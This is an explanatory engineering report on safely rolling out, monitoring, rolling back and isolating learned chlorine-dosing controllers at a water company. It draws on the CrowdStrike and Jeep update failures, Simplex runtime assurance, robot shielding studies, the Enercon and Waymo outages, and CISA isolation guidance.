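### Two faulty updates with no attacker

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US company that supplies security software for business computers, sent its customers a new file of detection rules that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the faulty file dated from 04:09 UTC and the restored version from 05:27, only 78 minutes later.

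CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule introduced that February. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch stayed hidden for months because every test, and every earlier rule of this type sent to customers, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file contained the first rule that required a specific value for that input. The program tried to read past the end of its input list, which crashed Windows. A validation tool had approved the file because it relied on the same wrong definition.

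CrowdStrike would have exposed the fault by loading that exact file into the real program on a few computers, with activity that triggered the rule, or by releasing it first to a small group of customers. It already released its program code in stages, beginning with its own staff, according to an earlier review (CrowdStrike, 2024). Its AI models shipped with the code, so they went through the same stages. CrowdStrike classed the rule files as configuration data and did not release them in stages. It has since added staged releases for these files, tests of each input, and more control for customers over when updates arrive.

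This is the most useful precedent for the water company, because a file of weights also looks like configuration data. A company that reviews new programs strictly could easily give a new model a lighter check. The case also shows that a file without code can still crash the program that reads it.

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an update to plug-in hybrid cars over the mobile network, and some then lost power while being driven, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the manufacturer's filing with the US road safety agency NHTSA, attributes the fault to new software in the telematics module, which links the car to outside networks. The software could disrupt communication with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, and that processor could reset with the car in motion.

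The recall covers 24,238 cars in the United States. The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update* quotes the manufacturer's estimate of 1,707 more in Canada. The manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October. It left the cause field blank in its filing, so the public record does not show how the fault got through testing.

A staged release would have caught the fault more reliably than a few test drives. Test drives might have been enough, since one owner told Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers*, that the car had shut off five times within two blocks. But the manufacturer called the communication problem intermittent, so a short drive could have missed it. NHTSA had received over 200 complaints by 14 October, about one for every 120 cars recalled. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 cars would have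 produced about eight complaints in four days, while the other 23,000 stayed on the old software.

The update changed a module that does not drive the car but, according to The Autopian, communicates with the hybrid processor to support features such as remote start. At the water company, an update to a pump's monitoring box therefore needs a test with the pump running, even if the supplier says the box only reports data.

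### Local approval and the moment of switching

Forty works with four releases a year need about 160 approvals a year, few enough for a person to consider each one seriously. The approver should be someone who is responsible for the water at that works and can refuse without justifying the delay to the training team. Hurd reports that Jeep owners could put off the update indefinitely, but most had no reason to do so until other people's cars had failed. To give approvers evidence for their decision, a useful summary would show what changed, the worst test results, the shadow doses that differed most from the old model's, and how to return to the old model.

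The approver can sign the package with a key kept at the works, and the dosing controller can reject any package without that signature. An intruder who stole all the central signing keys would still have to persuade someone at each works to sign. Local approval slows urgent corrections, but for a chlorine model the delay matters little because the works can return to the old model or a simpler controller in the meantime.

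Uptane gives a parked car as an example of safe conditions for installing an update. A treatment works runs continuously, so its staff have to pick a quiet period, such as a weekday morning with steady flow, clear raw water, a full reservoir downstream and the laboratory open. A Friday evening is a poor choice. The new model should start from the current dose and move away from it gradually, which control engineers call bumpless transfer.

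### What five works can show in 14 days

The company first switches over 5 of its 40 works and watches them for 14 days, which gives 5 × 14 = 70 site-days. If no fault occurs, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3 ÷ 70, or 4% per site-day. This is because the chance of 70 site-days without a fault is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, where *p* is the chance of a fault per site-day, and this falls to 5% when *p* is about 4%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* trials without a fault.

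So the two weeks without a fault only rule out fault rates above about 4% per site-day. At 4%, the full fleet of 40 sites would average 1.6 faults a day.

| True fault rate per site-day | Chance that the trial reveals a fault | Faults to expect at 40 works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 4 a day |
| 4% | 94% | 1.6 a day |
| 1% | 51% | 1 every 2.5 days |
| 0.1% | 7% | 1 every 25 days |

The trial is very good at catching faults that appear almost everywhere at once, like CrowdStrike's, but poor at catching rare ones. Adding a second stage with 15 works for another 14 days raises the total to 280 site-days and lowers the limit to about 1%. Reaching 0.1% would take 3,000 site-days, or 75 days at all 40 works, and by then the next model would be almost due.

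The site-days are also less independent than the formula assumes. If all five works have dry weather for the fortnight, the trial provides no evidence about storms. The company should choose works with different raw water and keep the trial open until at least one has had a difficult day. It should also define a fault in advance, for example as chlorine below its target for more than 15 minutes.

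Given these figures, a company should skip a release unless the new model is clearly better. Each new model resets the count to zero, so a company that replaces its model every 90 days never collects more than 3,600 site-days on any version. The figures also mean that the works cannot rely on the trial alone and still needs its local dose limits after the model has passed.

Central software makes staged releases practical. Siemens notes that updating fifty stations across three sites would take fifty manual operations without its management program, which supports staged rollout and rollback. Even with such a program, each site should give final permission for its own updates.

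### Watching the new model and going back

After the switch, the old model can run in shadow, computing outputs without controlling the plant. If the two models' outputs diverge, staff can look for the reason before water quality declines. The 35 works still on the old model provide a comparison, since a problem that appears only at the five works using the new model is unlikely to come from the weather. Because some harm is slow to appear, staff should review laboratory results and any customer complaints before they widen the release.

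Protection against old versions can block a legitimate rollback. If model 7 is faulty and the company wants model 6 back, a plant that rejects lower version numbers will reject model 6, whether the company or an intruder sends it. Uptane's deployment guide discusses two ways around this. The manufacturer can leave the release counter unchanged from one version to the next, which is simple but lets an intruder who has compromised the director install any older version. Or it can use the offline keys to give the older file a new, higher counter. The guide recommends this slower method over the first because it is more secure.

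If the works keeps the previous package on site, a quicker option is for a person there to restore it by hand. This needs no message from outside, and the cloud cannot trigger it. Staff should rehearse the process before switching to the new package, since that package may have changed a setting that the old model needs.

In both faulty updates, recovering was harder than withdrawing the file. CrowdStrike restored the good version within 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing couldn't stay online to receive it. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. A site therefore needs a rollback that works when the new software has crashed and the network is down. If neither the new model nor the previous one is usable, the fallback controller takes over.

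At Jeep, a second update fixed the fault by restoring the old software while engineers worked on a permanent repair, according to Hurd (2025) in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, told them to wait for another notice. Owners could not tell whether they had the good or bad version, because the car's screen showed the same version number for both. The control room at each works should therefore display the fingerprint of the model that is actually running.

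A rollback restores the old model at once, but it doesn't correct water that has already been underdosed. If a contact tank holds an hour's flow, that water keeps leaving it for about an hour after the rollback. Operators may have to add chlorine further downstream or stop the outflow.

### Rules that approve changes in advance

In some regulated industries, a company cannot simply install a retrained model, because the regulator approved only the old one. Two sets of rules let the regulator give part of the approval in advance.

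The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer significantly changes an approved medical device. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for an AI device should have three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan are still subject to the normal rule. The plan can also cover changes that differ from one hospital to another, like the water company's 40 versions.

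UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. Under the regulation, authorities mainly approve the manufacturer's update process. The manufacturer must track software versions and assess whether each update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs their approval again. The manufacturer must also check whether an update affects other systems the vehicle needs to operate safely, which is the kind of effect that stopped the Jeeps. The United States does not apply the regulation, so it did not cover the American cars.

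The regulation requires that a vehicle be able to return to the previous version, or reach a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. The Jeep update would probably have met that requirement, because it installed successfully and caused trouble afterwards.

Neither rule applies to a water company, but the FDA's approach is the better one to follow because it requires engineers to say in advance which changes are routine. The company could treat retraining on newer data as routine if the inputs, dose limits and tests stay the same. A new input, a wider dose range or a new file format would need a full review.

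The objection to advance approval is that nobody outside the company examines each new model before it goes live. Safety then depends on the tests in the plan, which can let small losses in performance add up. If the plan accepts any model that performs at most 2% worse than the one before, eight releases over two years could all pass and leave performance 15% lower. The company should compare every new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

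## Keeping the process running when the network is lost

An installed chlorine model can calculate a dose without the cloud. But a works that loses its connection also loses the hourly pumping schedule, any readings that come from elsewhere, help from head office and later corrections to the model. It has to detect the loss, switch to a controller that can work with what remains, and perhaps run that way for months. The same applies when staff disconnect a works on purpose, except that they can prepare for it.

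### How a site notices the loss

A warning can't arrive over a broken link, so the site has to detect an outage from missing messages. It usually does this with a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals. If the cloud sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and 1% are lost at random, a site that treats one missed heartbeat as an outage will have about 86 false alarms a day. If it waits for three misses in a row, it will have about one every four months and still detect a real outage within roughly half a minute. Losses tend to come in clusters, so engineers should check this setting against a log of the actual link.

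The heartbeat should come from the program whose results the plant uses. A reply from the cloud gateway shows only that the gateway is running, and the gateway can still reply after the scheduling program behind it has crashed.

Heartbeats also don't detect a sensor that fails while the link stays up. Suppose two of the chlorine model's twelve inputs, the turbidity at an upstream river gauge and a rain forecast, come from outside the works. Each needs a time stamp and its own age limit, such as 15 minutes for the gauge and six hours for the forecast. The works should also treat a reading that never changes as suspect, because a faulty gauge may keep sending its last value with a fresh time stamp.

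The pumping controller has the simplest response to an outage. It follows the last schedule until that runs out, then turns the pumps on and off based only on the reservoir level. This raises electricity costs but maintains the water supply.

### Five levels of control

Chlorine dosing needs more fallback steps, because the works can lose its data, its model or its instruments separately. The table lists these steps in order, with invented thresholds.

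| What sets the dose | Move down a level when | Return to this level when |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller with all its data | An outside reading passes its age limit | All outside readings have been current for 60 minutes without a break |
| Learned controller with local data only | A local input fails, a monitor rejects the dose, or chlorine stays below target for 15 minutes | Staff have fixed the fault, the model's shadow doses have been acceptable for two hours, and an operator agrees |
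| Fallback controller | The flow meter or chlorine analyser fails | The instruments agree with two hand tests an hour apart |
| Operator, by hand | Nobody can reach the works within 30 minutes, or hand tests keep showing too little chlorine | An operator is on site and the water in the contact tank passes a hand test |
| Safe state: the works closes its outlet and customers draw on the reservoir | There is no lower level | |

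A serious fault can skip levels. If the computer that runs the model crashes, the fallback controller, a simpler and well-understood program, takes over at once, regardless of what data is available. Here it starts from the local default of 1.0 mg/l, sets the pump in proportion to the flow, and slowly corrects the dose using the analyser's reading.

Running the learned controller on local data takes preparation. Engineers cannot replace a missing turbidity reading with zero, because zero means perfectly clear water and the model would set the dose accordingly. They can either train a second model on the ten local inputs or train one model with the outside inputs removed at random and a marker showing which ones are missing. Either version needs the full set of release tests, including tests under storm conditions, since a storm can cut the link and muddy the river at the same time.

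Control should move down quickly and up slowly. Suppose a faulty link repeatedly works for 20 minutes and then fails for 20. The river reading passes its 15-minute limit in every outage, so a works that returned to full data as soon as the link recovered would change controllers 72 times a day, and each change can shift the dose. With the 60-minute rule, the works moves down once and stays there until somebody repairs the link.

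Manual operation is less available than the table suggests. The company has enough staff to run only three of its 40 works by hand, so if a fault affects all of them, the fallback controller has to run the other 37 without manual support.

### The Simplex architecture

Switching from the learned controller to the fallback is the hardest step to time. If the works waits until the water is already bad, the fallback controller may not correct it soon enough. The Simplex architecture is designed to switch early enough. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches to the verified controller while it can still recover the process.

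Lui Sha, who originated the design, illustrates the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A fast but unverified program sorts a list while a slow, proven one stands by. A small checker tests whether the fast program's list is in order, and a timer limits how long the program may take. If the list is wrong or late, the system outputs the slow program's result instead, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list, however badly the fast program performs.

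Control commands are harder to check than lists, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the verified controller could still keep the process within its limits after the command takes effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if the process is within all its limits, and as recoverable if the verified controller can also keep it there from then on. A car doing 60 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit the wall, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot brake in time.

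Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose verified controller only brakes. The rover's state is recoverable if its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the rover brakes at 1 metre per second squared, an obstacle is 5 metres ahead, and the learned controller keeps proposing to accelerate at the same rate. Every half-second, before the rover takes the next step, the monitor calculates where that step would put it half a second later and whether it could still stop from there.

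| Time | Speed now | Distance now | Distance after accelerating | Braking distance after accelerating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m/s | 5.00 m | 3.88 m | 3.13 m | Accept |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m/s | 3.88 m | 2.50 m | 4.50 m | Refuse and brake |

Braking from 2.5 metres per second takes 3.13 metres, so the rover stops 0.75 metres short of the obstacle. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next half-second would have accepted the second command too, because the rover would still have been 2.5 metres from the obstacle after that half-second. But it would then have been travelling at 3 metres per second and, even with full braking, would have hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second.

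The same reasoning gives a switching point for chlorine. Suppose the water leaving the works needs at least 0.3 mg/l, the level can fall by at most 0.02 mg/l every five minutes, and a new dose takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet. The works checks every five minutes, so the level could fall for 35 minutes before the fallback controller's correction arrived. It could drop by 0.14 mg/l in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller at 0.44 mg/l. If the target is 0.5 mg/l, that is only 0.06 mg/l below it. The company could widen this margin by measuring chlorine nearer the dosing point, where a correction shows sooner.

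A Simplex monitor can treat a missing command like a bad one, as Sha's timer does with a late list. A site whose learned controller runs elsewhere can therefore use one monitor to handle both network failures and faulty models. The monitor has to allow for the time it takes to detect that a command is missing, during which the process keeps running on the last command.

#### Handing control back

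In the traditional design, the verified controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues tested two ways to return control to the learned controller. The monitor can simulate the learned controller over a look-ahead period and switch back only if it would not have to intervene again in that time, or it can wait until the process is well away from the switching point. Both methods prevent rapid switching, and the exact look-ahead time or distance made little difference in their experiments.

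They also found that a learned controller can come to depend on its backup. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum using two learning algorithms. In one version, the verified controller replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learning algorithm trained on the replacement. In the other, the algorithm trained on the unrecoverable action, with a penalty. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in every test, and those trained with the penalty never did.

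The water company could repeat this mistake in the data it exports. If the log holds only the dose the works applied, the next model trains on the fallback controller's corrections without any record of what went wrong. The log should also contain the rejected dose and which controller was in charge.

#### What has to be verified

Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works despite all the faults the design allows for. At the water company, this means running the fallback controller and the monitor on separate hardware from the model, with no files or clock from the cloud.

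The Boeing 777 applies this principle with two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and the secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. Sha writes that the aircraft should stay within the range the secondary controller can handle, even while the normal controller is flying it.

Researchers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the backup and the monitor, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). They prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, and they apply the method to groups of simulated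 F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers occasionally give unsafe commands. This helps where no simple backup exists, but a treatment works has one, so verifying it in advance is easier.

Both approaches depend on correct information about the process. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe its full state, which fails if the chlorine analyser gives a wrong reading. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a switching threshold taken from tests is not a formal guarantee. The 0.44 threshold in the chlorine example is reliable only if the level never falls by more than 0.02 in five minutes.

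*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) illustrates the gap between a model and a real machine. It tests a Simplex monitor that can choose among several backup controllers. In a simulator that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one step ahead was enough to guarantee safety. Finding how far ahead the monitor really had to look took a second simulator, which included effects that those equations left out. Tests on a real mobile robot with a learned controller showed that the second simulator's figure was close to reality.

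### A robot that stops waiting for remote results

Simplex replaces the learned controller as a whole. A site can also keep it in charge and block only its bad actions, which Zheng and colleagues call shielding. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a shield to let a robot carry on when results from another computer arrive too late. Their design works in four steps:

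1. A program on the robot suggests up to 16 possible movements.
2. A large learned model, which may run on a nearby server, predicts how each movement would turn out and ranks them.
3. A shield on the robot removes every movement that fails any of eight fixed checks, such as joint limits, collisions and whether the robot could still brake to a stop afterwards.
4. The robot starts the best-ranked movement that remains.

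If the ranking is more than 300 milliseconds old or the link fails, the robot uses only the suggestions and the shield. The shield has no learned parts, so losing the model cannot change which movements it forbids. Zhong and colleagues considered penalizing dangerous movements instead of forbidding them, but a badly wrong model could still rank such a movement first, however large the penalty.

They compared the parts of this design on simulated household tasks, with 600 attempts for each combination:

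| What the robot uses | Success | Collisions | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Suggestions and shield (the mode after a link failure) | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Suggestions and ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Suggestions, ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Losing the link would therefore lower the success rate by seven points and leave the robot stuck almost twice as often, but collisions would hardly change. Some collisions still happen with the shield, because it guarantees only that a movement has passed its checks. According to Zhong and colleagues, it can miss hazards such as a transparent obstacle or a load that lengthens the stopping distance.

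They measured the delays on real computers. The median time to produce a ranking was 165 milliseconds on a local-network server and 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, so the robot could not produce its own ranking within the 300-millisecond limit. The shield took 14 milliseconds. They report that 0.4% of the server's rankings came too late, which at six decisions a second is about one every 40 seconds. The true rate may be higher, because they also report that the slowest 1% took at least 310 milliseconds, which is over the limit. This robot routinely drops to the simpler mode, so engineers should test that mode as thoroughly as normal operation.

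So far, only the parts of the design have been tested. Zhong and colleagues did not try the whole design on a real robot, and they measured delays and success rates separately, so their results do not show what happens when the link fails halfway through a movement. Their server was also on the same network as the robot, and a distant cloud would miss the limit more often.

### Why stopping is not always safe

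When no suggested movement passes the shield, Zhong and colleagues' robot stops, then backs up, then looks for a new plan, and finally asks a person for help. The water company's fallback sequence puts stopping last because stopping some equipment causes harm.

Sha describes a pump that lets a patient take painkillers by pressing a button. An overdose can kill, while a missed dose leaves the patient in pain, so the pump can safely withhold a dose. A ventilator cannot safely stop, because a patient who needs it to breathe may suffer lasting harm within minutes.

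| Process | What happens if it stops | Time before harm | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | Untreated water flows on towards customers | 20 to 60 minutes | Keep a fixed dose, then close the outlet while the reservoir lasts |
| Vehicle in traffic | It blocks the road and other drivers may hit it | Seconds to minutes | Leave the traffic lane, then stop |
| Ventilator | The patient gets no air | A few minutes | Keep a preset breathing rate and sound an alarm, with a hand-operated bag beside the bed |

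The times for chlorine are the contact times from the earlier example, because the water already in the tank has had its dose. The shortest is 20 minutes, less than the 30 minutes the ladder allows for an operator to reach the works, so the fallback has to keep dosing until the operator arrives, even without a working analyser. But if the flow stops, the dosing pump has to stop too, or chlorine will build up in the pipe.

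Closing the outlet is safe only for a limited time. A reservoir at 40% lasts about four hours at peak demand. After that, the mains lose pressure and dirty water can seep in through leaks. Engineers should write the time limit next to each safe state and state what happens when it expires.

### Wind turbines that lost their satellite link

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack disabled satellite modems across Europe. The German Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) attributes it to Russia. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its connection to 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines were still being controlled, though Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) could give the impression that they were not.

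The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, according to Enercon. The outage cut only the link to the company's service staff, who could no longer monitor the turbines or reset them after a fault. Grid operators had separate access and could still reduce a turbine's output if the grid required it.

Repairs were slow. Technicians had to replace damaged modems or install mobile connections, and many wind farms had no backup link. Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms by 22 March, while 618 were still cut off. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, over 95% of the turbines were back online, according to Enercon's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

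Even a function that can wait becomes a burden in such a long outage. If each turbine needed a reset once every 60 days (an invented rate), technicians would have to make about 97 visits a day for a job they normally do from a desk. Enercon's statements are good evidence that control was local, but they don't give the number of turbines that stopped and had to wait for a visit, or the amount of electricity lost.

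### Cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it crosses, and it stays where it is until they answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff give advice and do not drive the car.

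In a timeline for California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

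SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so the figure should be read as a number of stops. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped car blocked its way, and two fire calls at which cars blocked crews. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had closed to passengers, so suspending it did not clear the roads.

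Waymo's accounts describe a queue for staff but do not describe a failure of the mobile network. In a hypothetical case, ten people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last of them waits seven and a half minutes. Staffing that is ample on a normal day fails when one power cut makes many cars send requests at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

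Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is fair with respect to recognising the signals, but the software was also designed to make a car wait indefinitely for a reply. More staff would only have raised the number of requests at which that rule failed.

| | Enercon's turbines | Waymo's cars |
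|---|---|---|
| What stayed on the machine | All normal control | Driving, including most dark signals |
| What depended on people elsewhere | Monitoring and resets after faults | Confirmation at some dark signals |
| What the machine did without a reply | Kept generating, unless a fault stopped it | Waited in the road |
| Effect of waiting on others | Less electricity | Blocked traffic, buses and emergency crews |

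Enercon had the easier problem because a stopped turbine doesn't obstruct anyone. But the biggest difference between the cases is that the turbines needed a remote reply after a fault, while some of the cars needed one to finish a manoeuvre they had already begun.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. The marking also has to reach the car from outside, so it may not help if the mobile network fails along with the power. A car that had just passed several dark traffic signals could detect the blackout by itself.

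Having the chlorine controller ask a central operator to confirm any unusual dose is good advice, but if applied carelessly it could create the same weakness at the water company. If each confirmation takes two minutes and a regional storm makes all 40 works send a request at once, the last one waits 80 minutes. The works needs a rule for when no answer comes, such as using the fallback controller's dose after five minutes.

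### When an isolated model gets too old

Enercon's turbines needed no new control program during the eight weeks without contact, but a learned controller may need a new model because the process it was trained on keeps changing. CISA and ASD's ACSC call the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift" and attribute it to new data that differs from the training data and to changes in the production process. An isolated plant keeps its old model and has to detect the drift on site.

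The drift appears first in the model's predictions, so the works should record both the chlorine level the model predicted and the level the analyser measured. The measured level alone is a poor indicator because, if the water starts using up more chlorine, feedback from the analyser raises the dose and keeps the level near its target.

Suppose these differences normally scatter around zero by about 0.05 mg/l, and the water then begins to use up 0.02 mg/l more than the model predicts. That shift is too small to detect in a single reading, so the works has to average many. The uncertainty of an average is the scatter divided by the square root of the number of independent readings. Readings five minutes apart are too similar to count as independent, so suppose the works has one independent reading an hour. After a day, the uncertainty is 0.05 ÷ √24, or about 0.010 mg/l, and a shift of 0.02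 mg/l could still be chance. After a week, it is 0.05 ÷ √168, or about 0.004 mg/l, and the shift is clear.

A drifting analyser can hide the problem. If it reads 0.1 too high, the controller lowers the dose to match and the water has too little chlorine. The works therefore needs regular hand tests with separate equipment, which require no network. Staff should also compare the inputs with the ranges in the model package, since a model can be wrong about unfamiliar water before its errors add up. They should not rely on the model's confidence score. Zhong and colleagues warn that such scores lose their meaning when conditions differ from those used for calibration.

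The works can correct a small drift by adding a fixed amount to the model's estimate of how much chlorine the water uses up. That amount needs a limit, or it will cover up a model that no longer fits. The company could then retire an isolated model when any of these happens (the thresholds are invented):

- The weekly average error exceeds 0.05 mg/l for two weeks in a row.
- More than 5% of a week's readings fall outside the range of the training data.
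- Staff change the chlorine product, the dosing pump or the source of the water.
- The model has run for 180 days, the length of two normal releases, and no engineer has reviewed its record and extended the period.

Operators should retire the model as soon as the equipment changes, because waiting two weeks for errors to appear would mean testing it on customers. Age is the weakest of the four reasons to retire a model. A model trained on three years of data may still be accurate after 200 days, while one trained only on dry summers may fail in the first week of autumn rain.

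Retiring the model must not stop the dosing, so the fallback controller takes over. It is less precise, but it is easier to maintain in a long outage. Nobody at the works can retrain the model, but staff there can retune the fallback's few constants after a hand test. If the works needs the learned controller back before the link returns, a technician can bring a new package on a disk and put it through the usual checks.

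## Rehearsing isolation and reconnecting

A waterworks with a good fallback controller can still stop when its network is disconnected if its operators' passwords or its clocks depend on a server elsewhere. Diagrams seldom show these dependencies, so the water company has to look for them by cutting the connection on purpose. Since late 2025, several governments have urged operators to prepare for isolation, which means deliberately cutting a site's connections to other networks while it keeps operating.

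### How long a site should last on its own

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify*, published in October 2025, gives operators two goals. They should be able to isolate their vital equipment for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild that equipment completely and quickly. They need to be able to rebuild it because an intruder may already be inside when they cut the links.

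In May 2026, CISA called for plans to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications, internet access and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict, and that attackers will have some access to the control network. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that none of this is binding, but expects it to come up in insurance disputes or in court after an incident.

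The Australian target is more useful for design because it gives a company a number to test against. Over 90 days, each works would make 25,920 chlorine decisions and would not receive 2,160 pumping schedules from the cloud.

### The joint guide's six steps

On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart announced a joint guide to isolation, written with the FBI and international partners. It has six steps, which the water company could apply as follows:

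1. **List the vital systems.** These are the minimum needed to deliver the service. Surge protection, pressure control and chlorine dosing belong on the list, but the cloud's pumping schedule does not, since the pumps can follow the reservoir level.
2. **Identify critical customers and set a delivery target.** CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that energy utilities can choose to supply one customer before another, while water systems are not designed to work that way. The company therefore needs a minimum pressure and chlorine level for everyone, with tankers in reserve for hospitals.
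3. **Group networks and machines** by how critical they are and how exposed to attack.
4. **Map the connections and mark where to cut them.** The inventory of write paths supplies much of this map, but the company also has to add services that the works merely consults, such as a time server.
5. **Build the separation.**
6. **Write an isolation plan and test it.** Staff should keep a printed copy, because the file server may be on the wrong side of the cut.

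The fifth step takes the most work. CISA and ASD's ACSC define physical separation as sharing no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers, with other networks. They accept virtual networks, which use software settings to divide shared equipment, only as a temporary measure. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*).

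Some practitioners doubt that old plants can isolate their systems at all. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that some systems can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. The joint guide partly agrees, accepting that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for operators with scattered sites. It advises them to use a dedicated device to encrypt traffic sent over a phone company's lines, and to treat those lines as potentially hostile.

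Encryption keeps intruders out of a communications line but doesn't prevent the line from failing. If a waterworks reads its reservoir level over a phone company's network, for example, its engineers need another way to estimate the level, such as from the pressure in the main. Strand's objection supports starting with functions that are easy to separate, but it is weak grounds for skipping the test, which would show the company exactly which old systems cause the trouble.

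### Cutting off in stages

The guide includes a five-stage plan for a fictitious electricity company. The table adapts it to the water company, with invented triggers.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Example of a trigger | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for people working remotely, including suppliers | Official warning of attacks on similar controllers | Quick repairs from a distance |
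| 2 | Remote access from the company's own offices | A stolen staff password | Help from head-office engineers |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | An intruder in the office network | Cloud schedules, model deliveries and any two-way data export |
| 4 | Less important links between control networks | An intruder in a neighbouring utility | Automatic coordination between works |
| 5 | Every remaining link to each works | An intruder in one works' control network | All outside contact by network |

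The agencies want operators to set the triggers for isolation in advance and to be able to isolate completely, even if the plan is gradual. With written triggers, the person on duty at night doesn't have to argue about whether the warning is serious enough.

The water company should refuse pumping schedules from the cloud at stage 1. The electricity company's plan leaves automatic links open until stage 3, so an intruder who already controls the cloud could keep sending false schedules through the first two stages. Refusing schedules would only mean missing out on some cheap electricity, and a link the company can easily do without should close early, even if no person uses it to log in.

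Operators also need to check the isolation after the cut. The agencies recommend that they inspect their routing tables, which tell network equipment where to send traffic, and regularly try to connect across the gap from both sides. If an attempt succeeds, someone has left a path open or created a new one. During a long isolation, a staff member may well have created one by plugging in a phone to look up a manual.

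### Risks of staying isolated

CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge three risks of isolation: systems miss patches, people outside see less of what is happening, and staff rely on removable disks, which may be infected. The third risk grows over time because the computer that scans those disks may also stop receiving updates. After 90 days without updates, it would not recognise any malicious program that had appeared since isolation began.

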